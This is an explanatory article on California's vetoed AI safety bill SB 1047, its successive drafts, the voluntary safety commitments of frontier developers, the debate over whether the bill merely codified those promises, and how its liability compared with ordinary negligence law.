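# The "we already do this" argument over writing AI developers' safety practices into law

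## The bill and the promises it was compared with

California Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have placed legal safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill covered catastrophes, such as an AI model helping someone use a biological weapon, and left more familiar harms like deepfakes and lost privacy to other laws.

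Much of the argument over the bill was about the fact that many of the companies it would have bound had already publicly promised to do a good part of what it required. Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the bill, presented it as a "commonsense measure" to write those promises into law, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. OpenAI and other frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable and costly general-purpose models, still opposed it. They and their allies said they had no objection to safety testing, but objected to the bill's liability, vague standards, cost and imposition of rules from the wrong level of government. Whether that answer holds depends a good deal on what the bill and the promises contained.

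### What the final text required

The duties applied to a "covered model". Developers measure training, the process by which a model learns from data, by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, became a developer in its own right if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, but it had no power over the dollar thresholds, which changed only with inflation. When Wiener introduced the bill, his office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe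 Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that a model of this size would be substantially more powerful than any that then existed.

The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; casualties or damage on that scale from a model acting with limited human oversight in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them; and other comparably serious harms. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm resulting from information the model provided did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably have found that information elsewhere.

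Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. It also had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

The bill centred on a written safety and security protocol (SSP). The SSP had to set out the protections the developer would use, the procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the conditions that would trigger a shutdown, and how the SSP itself could change. The developer had to state these requirements specifically enough for an outsider to check whether it had met them. It then had to follow the SSP as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the SSP every year, publish a copy with only necessary redactions,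 and give California's Attorney General the full version on request.

A further set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. A company would have had to make this assessment even if it planned to use a new model only to work on its own software. The developer could not use or release the model at all if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

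"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law: what a careful developer would do in the circumstances. The bill gave courts four things to weigh in applying it:

- the quality of the SSP;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with the plans of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

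All of these were "relevant but not conclusive", so a company that kept to its own plan would have had good evidence in its favor but no guarantee of winning.

Several provisions let outsiders check whether developers were doing any of this. The bill required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Safety incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill protected employees and contractors from retaliation for taking concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor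 Commissioner, even if the model was too small to be covered or the company had broken no law. It also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the penalty would have been at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and court orders. The bill would have voided any contract provision that shifted the developer's liability onto its customers.

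### The earlier drafts

Many of the best-known objections were to wording that was no longer in the bill when the legislature voted. The bill went through ten amended versions between March and August 2024, so an objection that was fair in April could be out of date by September.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed the March version of the bill. That version required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model with the safeguards in place, unless an unreasonable risk of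 critical harm remained. This version had no $100 million floor, and it also covered models below the computing threshold that could be expected to perform about as well as those above it. A small company training an efficient model had some reason to worry about this draft, but much less reason to worry about the later ones.

By June the bill had dropped the safety determination and added the $100 million floor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, described a bill whose central requirement was that the SSP provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill kept the Frontier Model Division, which could levy fees, accredit auditors and advise the Attorney General on violations. From 2028 a developer would have needed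 a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model.

Wiener announced the largest changes on 15 August. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that he had removed the perjury penalty, dropped the Division and changed the legal standard. Calvin gave the full list in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so his descriptions are friendly, but the enrolled text confirms the main changes. Calvin wrote that "reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care" because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The old phrase sounds like a promise about results, whereas "reasonable care" concerns the developer's conduct and is a standard courts have long applied.

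The amendments removed only part of the state's power to act before any damage has occurred, although the usual summary is that they "removed pre-harm enforcement". In the June version, the Attorney General could obtain an injunction, damages or a shutdown order only in response to harm or an imminent risk, but the analysis attached no such condition to civil penalties. The August text required harm or an imminent threat for civil penalties and no longer included an express condition of that kind for injunctions. Calvin explained that ordinary California law already reserves injunctions for wrongs that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable when truly necessary". The state therefore lost the power to fine a company merely for a defective plan. It kept some power to go to court before a disaster, but nobody can say how much because no judge ever had to decide.

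Not every August change favored the companies. Developers now had to publish their SSPs and audit reports, which they would have sent to the Division under earlier drafts. Rules for auditors became binding. The amendments removed the Division but kept the Board of Frontier Models, which had been meant to oversee it. The board grew from five members to nine and would approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations. Audits in the final text began in 2026, two years earlier than in the June draft, although developers no longer needed an auditor's certificate before release.

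### What the companies had promised

The promises came in three batches. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House, meaning public promises about safety that no statute requires. They promised to test their systems for security risks before release, using both their own staff and outside experts. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders, share information about risks with governments and one another, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Other commitments, such as marking AI-generated content, had no counterpart in SB 1047.

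Some developers then wrote safety frameworks, company policies that set out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, set stricter precautions for each higher level, and committed the company to pause training if its precautions fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded risk from low to critical in areas including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and barred the release of any model still graded above medium after safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, named capability levels at which a model could become severely dangerous and proposed regular tests to give warning before a model reached them. All three companies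 set their own thresholds and could change them.

The third batch of promises came the same month, at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government, which hosted the meeting with South Korea, announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to common commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their models, to set up accountable internal governance, and to be open with the public about their approach. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. That promise is close to the bill's prohibition on release, and it is the most demanding of their joint commitments. The California Senate passed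 SB 1047 on the day the companies made it.

The table sets these promises beside the final text of the bill.

| What was promised | What the bill required | What the bill added |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and outside testing before release (White House) | An assessment of critical-harm risk before release, or before use beyond training and evaluation | Cover for internal use; test records that third parties could replicate |
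| A published safety framework (Seoul) | A written, published SSP before training | Minimum contents; a legal duty to follow the plan; the Attorney General's access to the full text |
| No development or deployment if the company cannot sufficiently mitigate the risks (Seoul) | No use or release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | A court, rather than the company, as final judge of the risk |
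| Protection of unreleased model weights (White House) | Reasonable cybersecurity before training starts | A fixed starting point and a legal standard |
| Information-sharing and public reporting on risks (White House, Seoul) | Incident reports within 72 hours; a signed yearly statement | Deadlines, and a named official to receive the reports |
| A pause in training if precautions fall behind (Anthropic's framework) | The ability to shut down every copy the developer controls | The same duty for all covered developers |
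| No shared promise of yearly audits or whistleblower protection | Both | Both, with penalties for auditors who misreport |

The bill and the promises overlap most in what a developer must do with a model, which is to test it, secure it, write down a plan, and hold it back if it is too dangerous. They overlap less on who checks the developer. Nothing in the White House or Seoul commitments gave a public official the right to read a company's unredacted plan or to sue over it. The sharpest difference may be in the third row, because "sufficiently mitigated" and "unreasonable risk" are both judgements of degree, and under the promises the company makes that judgement itself.

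### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, according to the legislature's log as reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16. Fortune (2024) reported that vote as 41 to 9, probably an early tally taken before some members had recorded their votes. The Senate agreed to the amendments on 29 August by 30 to 9, with eight more votes against than in May.

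Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so (Newsom 2024). He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. In his view, the bill was both too narrow and too broad because it regulated models by their size instead of their use.

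This objection has some merit. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the operation count in later years, but the $100 million floor would still have excluded any cheap model, however dangerous. The complaint about basic functions is weaker. The duties did apply to a large model whatever its users did with it, but they concerned mass casualties and damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and a model used mostly for summarising emails could still help someone make a weapon. Newsom's other reason was that the rules should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and keep pace with the technology.

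In his veto message, Newsom did not mention the voluntary commitments, let alone argue that they made a law unnecessary. He also did not address the objections about liability or the meaning of "reasonable care". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". To those who thought states should not regulate this, he answered that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. A year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the bill's digest (California Legislature, 2025).

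## The supporters' argument that the bill asked for what developers already did

### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

On 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly voted, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047. The letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, expressed support for "the intent behind some of its provisions", especially the aim of having companies develop and release frontier systems safely. Kwon objected to state regulation, arguing that weapons risks are a national security matter for federal agencies, that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down and push engineers out of California.

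Kwon also listed the White House commitments among the federal efforts already under way, and wrote that they had "reinforced our existing practices" and helped to formalise safety work across the industry. He described them as part of President Biden's executive order on AI, which came three months later and which companies could not sign, though elsewhere in the letter he had the sequence right. OpenAI was therefore claiming that it had done the promised things before it promised them.

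Wiener replied the same day in a statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He wrote that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", and took this as a sign that OpenAI found the core provisions reasonable. He also wrote that the bill asked large labs "to do what they've already committed to doing", by which he meant testing their models for catastrophic risks.

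Taken literally, the first claim is wrong, because Kwon named three provisions: the SSPs, the Attorney General's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models. But he objected to all three because a state would be running them. He did not say that an SSP required the wrong things, that the tests were impossible or that "reasonable care" was unclear, and he never mentioned audits, penalties or the shutdown requirement. So Wiener was right that OpenAI had not criticized the bill's content, which is a little surprising, since other opponents had spent the summer attacking it.

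Wiener's inference from OpenAI's silence is weaker. Kwon wrote that he was outlining "some of our key concerns", and he aligned OpenAI with other opponents who had gone further. Eight of California's members of Congress, for example, had told Newsom that it was unreasonable to expect developers to control what users do with their products (NetChoice, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom*, 2024). A company lobbying a senator may just pick the argument it thinks will work best. Wiener had also reduced the bill to its most popular duty, testing models. OpenAI had promised to do that, but the companies had made no joint promise of yearly outside audits, which the bill also required.

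### Others who made the argument

Wiener had been making this argument since at least the start of July. In a letter to the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener (2024) wrote that the large labs had already publicly committed to the testing the bill would require. He was partly answering the claim that the bill would drive companies out of California, and argued that nobody relocates to escape a test they have said they will run anyway. Neither firm trained frontier models, although both owned stakes in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

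Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, used the point to argue that compliance would be cheap. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast on 19 August that the companies said they could take these measures and still compete at the frontier, and that the sponsors were taking them at their word. He put the cost of compliance at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training a model, a rough estimate based on conversations with people who knew the work.

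The members of Congress had suggested that the science of testing was too young for a legal requirement. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that also sponsored the bill, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that many of the top labs had already agreed to such testing at the White House. That agreement does not show that a legal requirement was feasible. A company can sincerely promise to test its models and then find that the available tests are poor, and under a promise nobody penalises it for that.

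Better evidence of feasibility came from current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In September, around 120 of them signed a statement calling it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms and to install reasonable safeguards, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had worked at Google, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems. Thirty-seven still worked for companies that opposed the bill (19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta), according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. The signers were self-selected and a small part of the workforce, and they said companies could take these steps, not that their employers already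 did.

Two former OpenAI employees drew the harshest conclusion. The day after Kwon's letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that AI developers had already "largely agreed to" the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. The main difference, they wrote, was that developers would now have to show the public that they were keeping their word. They argued that OpenAI's opposition to a law made up mostly of its own promises raised questions about "the strength of those commitments". They compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes and then judged that the bill would probably do more good than harm. Both men knew OpenAI from the inside, but they were not neutral, having resigned because they no longer trusted the company on safety.

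### Binding competitors as well

Supporters argued that even if companies already did what the bill required, a law would also bind their competitors. Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an op-ed that Wiener's office had helped to place in Fortune, argued that moving from voluntary to legal commitments would "level the competitive playing field". A week earlier, Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had written to state leaders with Hinton, the lawyer Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they wrote that the public could not rely on voluntary commitments when companies had "such massive incentives to do otherwise".

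Suppose two companies each train a model for $100 million, and testing and safeguards cost $5 million, which is within the range Calvin gave, and delay release by a month. A company that skips the work saves the money and gets to market first. The careful company then has to choose between its promise and its market share, and Wiener expected promises to shift under that kind of pressure or when a company changed its leadership. A law that binds both companies removes the advantage of skipping the work. Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues argue in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that without regulation, responsible companies are at a competitive disadvantage.

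If this is right, a company that intends to keep its promises should be better off under the law, because it pays for the testing either way and the law makes its rivals pay too. This makes opposition harder to explain. Calvin offered one explanation on the podcast, arguing that companies that ask for regulation often want the government to impose their current practice on everyone else while they certify their own compliance.

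The competition argument has limits. Sixteen companies had signed the Seoul commitments, including firms from France, South Korea and China, so in 2024 the worry was less often a rival that had promised nothing than one that might break its promises. A law also evens out competition only among the developers it covers. Wiener said that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), replying to him on 2 August, said that the text did not limit it to such developers and that they could escape it by moving away. Both sides drew on the same Supreme Court case, which concerned California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states. Calvin concluded that California may regulate what companies sell there even if they make it elsewhere. Andreessen Horowitz argued that, under the same ruling, a majority of the justices would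 still strike down a state law that burdened interstate commerce too heavily for its local benefits. Calvin's reading fits a company that sells access to its model in California fairly well. It is less clear what the state could have done about a developer abroad that posted a model online.

### The same premise on the other side

Opponents also cited the White House commitments to argue that California did not need a law. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, a flyer from a business coalition urging legislators to vote no, called for a national approach and said this was why many coalition members had signed the commitments. It added that the federal government was already acting, and pointed to draft guidance for developers from the US AI Safety Institute. Kwon had made a similar argument from the commitments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom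 Letter SB 1047* (2024) did not mention them, but called the bill's requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal efforts. These two objections are hard to reconcile unless the federal efforts were also premature.

Supporters and industry groups both said that the companies already did what the bill asked. Supporters concluded that a law would cost little, while industry groups concluded that it would achieve little. The industry argument depends on companies keeping their promises without being forced to, and the supporters' argument depends on the law costing nothing to companies that keep them. If both were true, the bill would have done neither harm nor good, and the summer-long fight over it would be hard to explain.

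Both sides expected the law to change something. The California Chamber of Commerce coalition warned in the same flyer of high compliance costs and a "potentially devastating" effect on the AI industry. It stayed consistent by attributing those costs to things outside the promised practices, namely liability for what third parties do with a model, the duty on computing providers to identify customers, the shutdown requirement and vague definitions. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public" (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). By his account, the bill would have added enforcement, which a company may reasonably count as a cost.

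Some opponents argued against the bill without relying on the promises. NetChoice, a technology trade association, and its seven co-signers told Newsom that the harms in the bill were "entirely theoretical" and that the state should punish misuse instead of regulating how companies develop models. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and AI investor, made much the same case in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. Pointing out that OpenAI had promised to run safety tests does not answer people who think the tests address an imaginary problem. The argument from existing practice answers only the companies that made the promises, and not all of them opposed the bill. Microsoft, which had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, told KQED that it had taken no position.

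### The argument in premises

Supporters usually made the argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it goes something like this:

1. Frontier developers have promised to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks, to guard against those risks, and to hold a model back if they cannot.
2. They keep these promises, or say that they do.
3. SB 1047 would have required the same things.
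4. A legal duty adds nothing to the cost of a practice that a company already follows.
5. So the bill would have cost these developers nothing.
6. A company that opposes a safety law that costs it nothing probably doubts that it will keep its promises.

The first premise is true. The second depends on how the companies have acted since. The third is roughly true of testing, security, written plans and holding back dangerous models, and false of audits and whistleblower protection. Supporters rarely stated the fourth, but the fifth does not follow without it.

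The fourth premise is also false. A law requiring every car to carry a device that reports its speed to the police would burden even a driver who truthfully says she never speeds. She would have to buy the device, it might misread and get her fined, and she could no longer speed without being reported on the one night she needed to get someone to hospital.

Supporters could make the more modest claim that the law costs a company *little* unless it breaks its word. This is closer to what Calvin argued, and it is a much better argument. But it depends on how small the cost is, and the accusation in the sixth step weakens as the cost rises.

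### What a law adds to the cost

The parts of that cost fit into a simple expression. It is this reference's own, and nobody in the debate used it:

added cost = D + q × L + V

- D is the cost of the paperwork and audits that prove the company is following the practice. It leaves out the testing itself, which the company says it already pays for.
- q is the chance that an authority, such as a court, finds the practice inadequate.
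- L is what the company loses if that happens, beyond what it would lose under existing law.
- V is the value to the company of being free to change the practice.

Because q and L are multiplied, a small change in either can matter a great deal. As a hypothetical example, if L is $500 million and q is one in a thousand, the middle term is $500,000, a small amount for a company training a $100 million model. If q is one in fifty, the term is $10 million. Two people who agree about everything else in the bill could therefore disagree about this term by a factor of 20 because one trusts the courts less.

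A company's objection to D isn't evidence about whether it keeps its promises, since a company with excellent tests still has to pay the auditor. Andreessen Horowitz objected to the bill's detailed protocols, annual reviews and outside audits, but mainly on behalf of startups, and conceded that such duties might look simple to "a large, established company". Calvin's single-digit percentage covered all the measures, including work that the companies said they were already doing, so D would have been only part of that percentage for them. If a company that size had complained only about the paperwork, it would be fair to wonder whether that was its real objection.

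Objections to q are harder to interpret, because a careful company that fears a wrong ruling and a careless one that fears a correct ruling will both call the standard vague. One way to tell them apart is to ask what change would satisfy them. The careful company should accept a clearer standard that is just as strict, while the careless one needs a looser standard.

An objection to L shows mainly how much a company has at stake. Even a company that is confident in its tests might worry about a small chance of a ruinous judgment, much as careful surgeons buy malpractice insurance. The objection is awkward for anyone who also thinks the catastrophes are fictional. Bengio and colleagues argued that if the risks are science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. Under the final text, fines required actual harm or an imminent threat, so without such risks q × L would have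 been close to zero, but D would have remained. Luisa Rodriguez pressed Calvin on this point in an interview for 80,000 Hours, telling him it was "dismissive" to suggest that the bill cost nothing if the risks were unreal.

A company acting in good faith could therefore object to D, q or L. An objection based on V looks more suspicious, because a company that wants to be free to change its practice might do so. The reason may still be innocent, since the company may expect to find better tests. Anthropic asked Wiener to respect "the evolving nature of risk reduction practices", as KQED reported. But SB 1047 let each developer write and revise its own SSP, so a company would have kept much of its freedom to change its practice. It would mainly have lost the freedom to do less than a court considered reasonable. Few companies would defend that freedom openly, so outsiders can only estimate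 V from the opposition that the other terms don't explain.

The expression leaves out two things. The first is the benefit of having competitors under the same duty, which a company should subtract from the total. The second is the fear of what might come next. Calvin thought that many opponents were not especially worried about this bill and saw it as a first step towards stopping AI development, or as a model that other states would copy. Someone who believes this could oppose a bill that cost nothing, and we could learn nothing about their safety practices from that opposition.

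The expression also assumes that the companies already do the testing, as they say. A company that does not would face all of the costs above plus the cost of the testing itself. Saunders and Kokotajlo suspected OpenAI of hiding this extra cost. Opposition to the bill is evidence for their suspicion only if the costs to a company that already tests were too small to explain that opposition.

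## The liability objection

In the expression D + q × L + V, L is the amount a developer would lose in court beyond what it could already lose under existing law. Many of the industry's letters against SB 1047 were about this additional loss. Their underlying concern, which supporters tended to skip, was that running a safety test by choice is quite different from defending that test in court.

A company that tests voluntarily decides which tests to run, when it has run enough of them and how worrying the results are. Under SB 1047, a court could have reviewed all of those decisions after a disaster, using the company's own records. Many of those records would have existed because of the bill. For example, the signed yearly statement to the Attorney General would have had to assess the critical harms the model could reasonably cause, and the risk that following the safety and security protocol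 (SSP) would not be enough to prevent them.

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives useful answers to 3 out of 200 questions about making a virus more dangerous. The developer adds filters, decides that the remaining risk is small and releases the model. Two years later, someone uses the model in an attack. The state's lawyers now have a document in which the company described more or less what went wrong. The company may have behaved well, but jurors who have just heard about the deaths may find that hard to believe.

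Developers already face a version of this problem, though. In an ordinary negligence suit, victims can demand a company's internal test results even if no statute required the company to record them. A company that skipped testing to avoid leaving a record would probably look worse than one that tested and misjudged the results. The bill would have made the records more complete and harder to avoid.

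### Three letters about three drafts

The three best-known versions of the objection each addressed a different text. Meta wrote first, on 25 June 2024, when the current draft was dated 20 June (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2024). *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) reports that Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told Newsom's staff and key lawmakers that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent. He thought companies would therefore stop releasing their models openly, leaving startups with only a handful of models to build on. Sherman also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of tests for which no benchmarks existed (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open sourcing and that the Attorney General would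 enforce it only in limited and extreme circumstances.

On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz made the fullest legal argument, about the 3 July draft of SB 1047. Wiener had said developers were already liable under existing law. The firm answered that their liability under tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, was limited because a contract between developer and user governs most software. The bill would add a long list of duties, large fines, and court orders to shut down or delete a model. The firm also objected that the bill put duties on developers that never released anything, whereas even a manufacturer that is liable without fault for a defective product becomes liable only once it sells or distributes the product.

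Much of the letter was about perjury. Officers would have had to swear to judgements about how bad a harm might be and how likely their precautions were to fail, and the firm feared prosecutors could charge an officer who left out a severe but unlikely outcome. It expected lawyers to advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the statements less useful to the state. Some critics went further and said developers could go to prison for releasing a model that caused harm, which Wiener called "false and absurd". He was right, since the crime would have been lying in the certification. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that perjury has to be willful, and the August amendments removed the perjury clause anyway.

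In its flyer on the bill as amended in August, the California Chamber of Commerce coalition acknowledged the change on perjury. It mainly objected that a developer would be liable for harm from any model someone else built on the developer's model. The coalition compared this to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever put the engine in a dangerous car, and then holding the designer "automatically liable" if somebody did.

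### What a developer could already lose

Someone suing for negligence in California has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of injury the courts compensate.

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, with no exception for AI developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed it as existing law in its analysis of SB 1047.

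Judges and law professors often explain the standard of care with a rule of thumb from Learned Hand, a federal judge, who compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Leaving out a precaution looks negligent when:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a filter costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million disaster by two percentage points. The expected saving is $10 million, so a careful company installs the filter. If the filter lowers the chance by only half a point, the expected saving is $2.5 million and the company can reasonably do without it. Juries don't work through this arithmetic, but it illustrates the standard. The California Chamber of Commerce asked in its flyer whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the possibility of a critical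 harm. Under ordinary negligence it could, because the standard has never required anyone to eliminate risk.

Under the economic loss rule, a person who has lost only money, with no injury or property damage, usually can't sue for negligence. Andreessen Horowitz relied on *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank*, a 2022 decision in which the California Supreme Court refused to let a homeowner sue his bank in negligence over its handling of his request to change his mortgage terms. The court left that kind of dispute to the parties' contract. The same reasoning would apply to a firm that licenses an AI model and loses sales because the model wrote faulty code.

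The economic loss rule does not help a developer much with the harms in SB 1047. Someone poisoned in an attack has no contract with the company that trained the model, and her loss isn't merely financial. The rule matters more for cyberattacks. If an attack closes a payment network for a week without physically damaging anything, the shops that lose business have suffered purely financial losses, and many of their negligence claims would probably fail. SB 1047 counted $500 million of "damage" from an attack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm, without specifying that the damage had to be physical. Andreessen Horowitz was probably right that the bill would have extended liability in that case, although such cases are a small part of what the bill covered.

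Liability is hardest to settle when someone else deliberately misuses the product. Courts ask roughly whether the defendant should have foreseen the misuse and could reasonably have guarded against it. A crime that was too remote or extraordinary breaks the causal chain between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. A hardware shop is not liable for a burglary committed with a crowbar it sold. But a chemical supplier that ships a nerve-agent ingredient to a stranger without asking questions may well be liable, because the risk of that misuse was the reason to be careful.

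A general-purpose AI model falls somewhere between the crowbar and the nerve-agent ingredient, and lawyers can argue that it resembles either one. A developer whose own tests had pointed to a misuse would have trouble calling it unforeseeable. Defendants can also blame an independent cause, and the California Legislature's analysis of AB 316 noted that with AI this might be the system itself. AB 316, a 2025 bill, was written to stop developers and users from defending themselves on the ground that an AI had acted autonomously. TechNet and Chamber of Progress, two trade associations that had fought SB 1047, also opposed AB 316, presumably because they thought the defence was worth keeping. They argued that the bill would lead to greater liability, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

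Wiener's reply that developers were already liable is therefore sound for deaths and injuries that a careful company would have foreseen, but much less certain for a crime that no one foresaw.

### What SB 1047 would have added

The table compares ordinary negligence law with the final text.

| Issue | Ordinary negligence law | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Injured people | The Attorney General; injured people keep their existing claims |
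| A third party's crime | The developer pays if it should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it | Harm counts if the model "materially enabled" it |
| Purely financial loss | The claim usually fails | The Attorney General might have recovered it |
| Limits on liability in customer contracts | Courts often enforce them | Void for violations of the bill |
| Affiliated companies | Usually not liable for one another | Jointly liable if the group purposely and unreasonably arranged itself to avoid liability |
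| Fines | None | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then up to 30 percent |

The row about third-party crime matters most because mass-casualty weapons were first on the bill's list of critical harms, and most scenarios of that kind involve a human attacker using the model. The bill made developers responsible for guarding against such attackers, so a developer facing the Attorney General could not have argued that this was someone else's job. It could still have argued that it had done the job carefully.

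The Chamber coalition was wrong to describe developers as "automatically liable". The Attorney General had to prove a violation, and the final text required "reasonable care" where earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance". The text also excluded harms that a developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. The engine designer in the coalition's analogy would have had to take reasonable care in checking what people might do with the engine, but would not have had to give a guarantee.

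A lawyer for the companies could still have found places where the bill was stricter than ordinary negligence. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that sentence did not mention care, so a developer that investigated thoroughly and missed the danger might have broken the rule without being negligent. A court might have read "unreasonable risk" to mean a risk that a careful developer would have noticed, but the text did not say so. Developers also had to implement their SSPs "as written", so a company could have violated the bill by skipping a step that no jury would otherwise have expected of it. That gave companies some reason to promise less, although courts would also have compared their SSPs with those of their competitors. Anthropic, which also worried about liability, proposed a different arrangement based on companies' own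 plans.

The bill gave the victims of a disaster no new right to sue a developer, but it might have helped them indirectly. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law and so caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. The defendant can rebut the presumption. SB 1047 did not rule this out, so victims might also have used a missing audit or an ignored SSP in private lawsuits, if they could connect it to their injuries.

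### The fines beside the damages

Andreessen Horowitz called the bill's fines "massive". Under the final text, the state could collect them only after harm or an imminent threat, and only for violations on or after 1 January 2026. A violation that led to a single injury could have been enough, because the harm did not have to be a critical harm.

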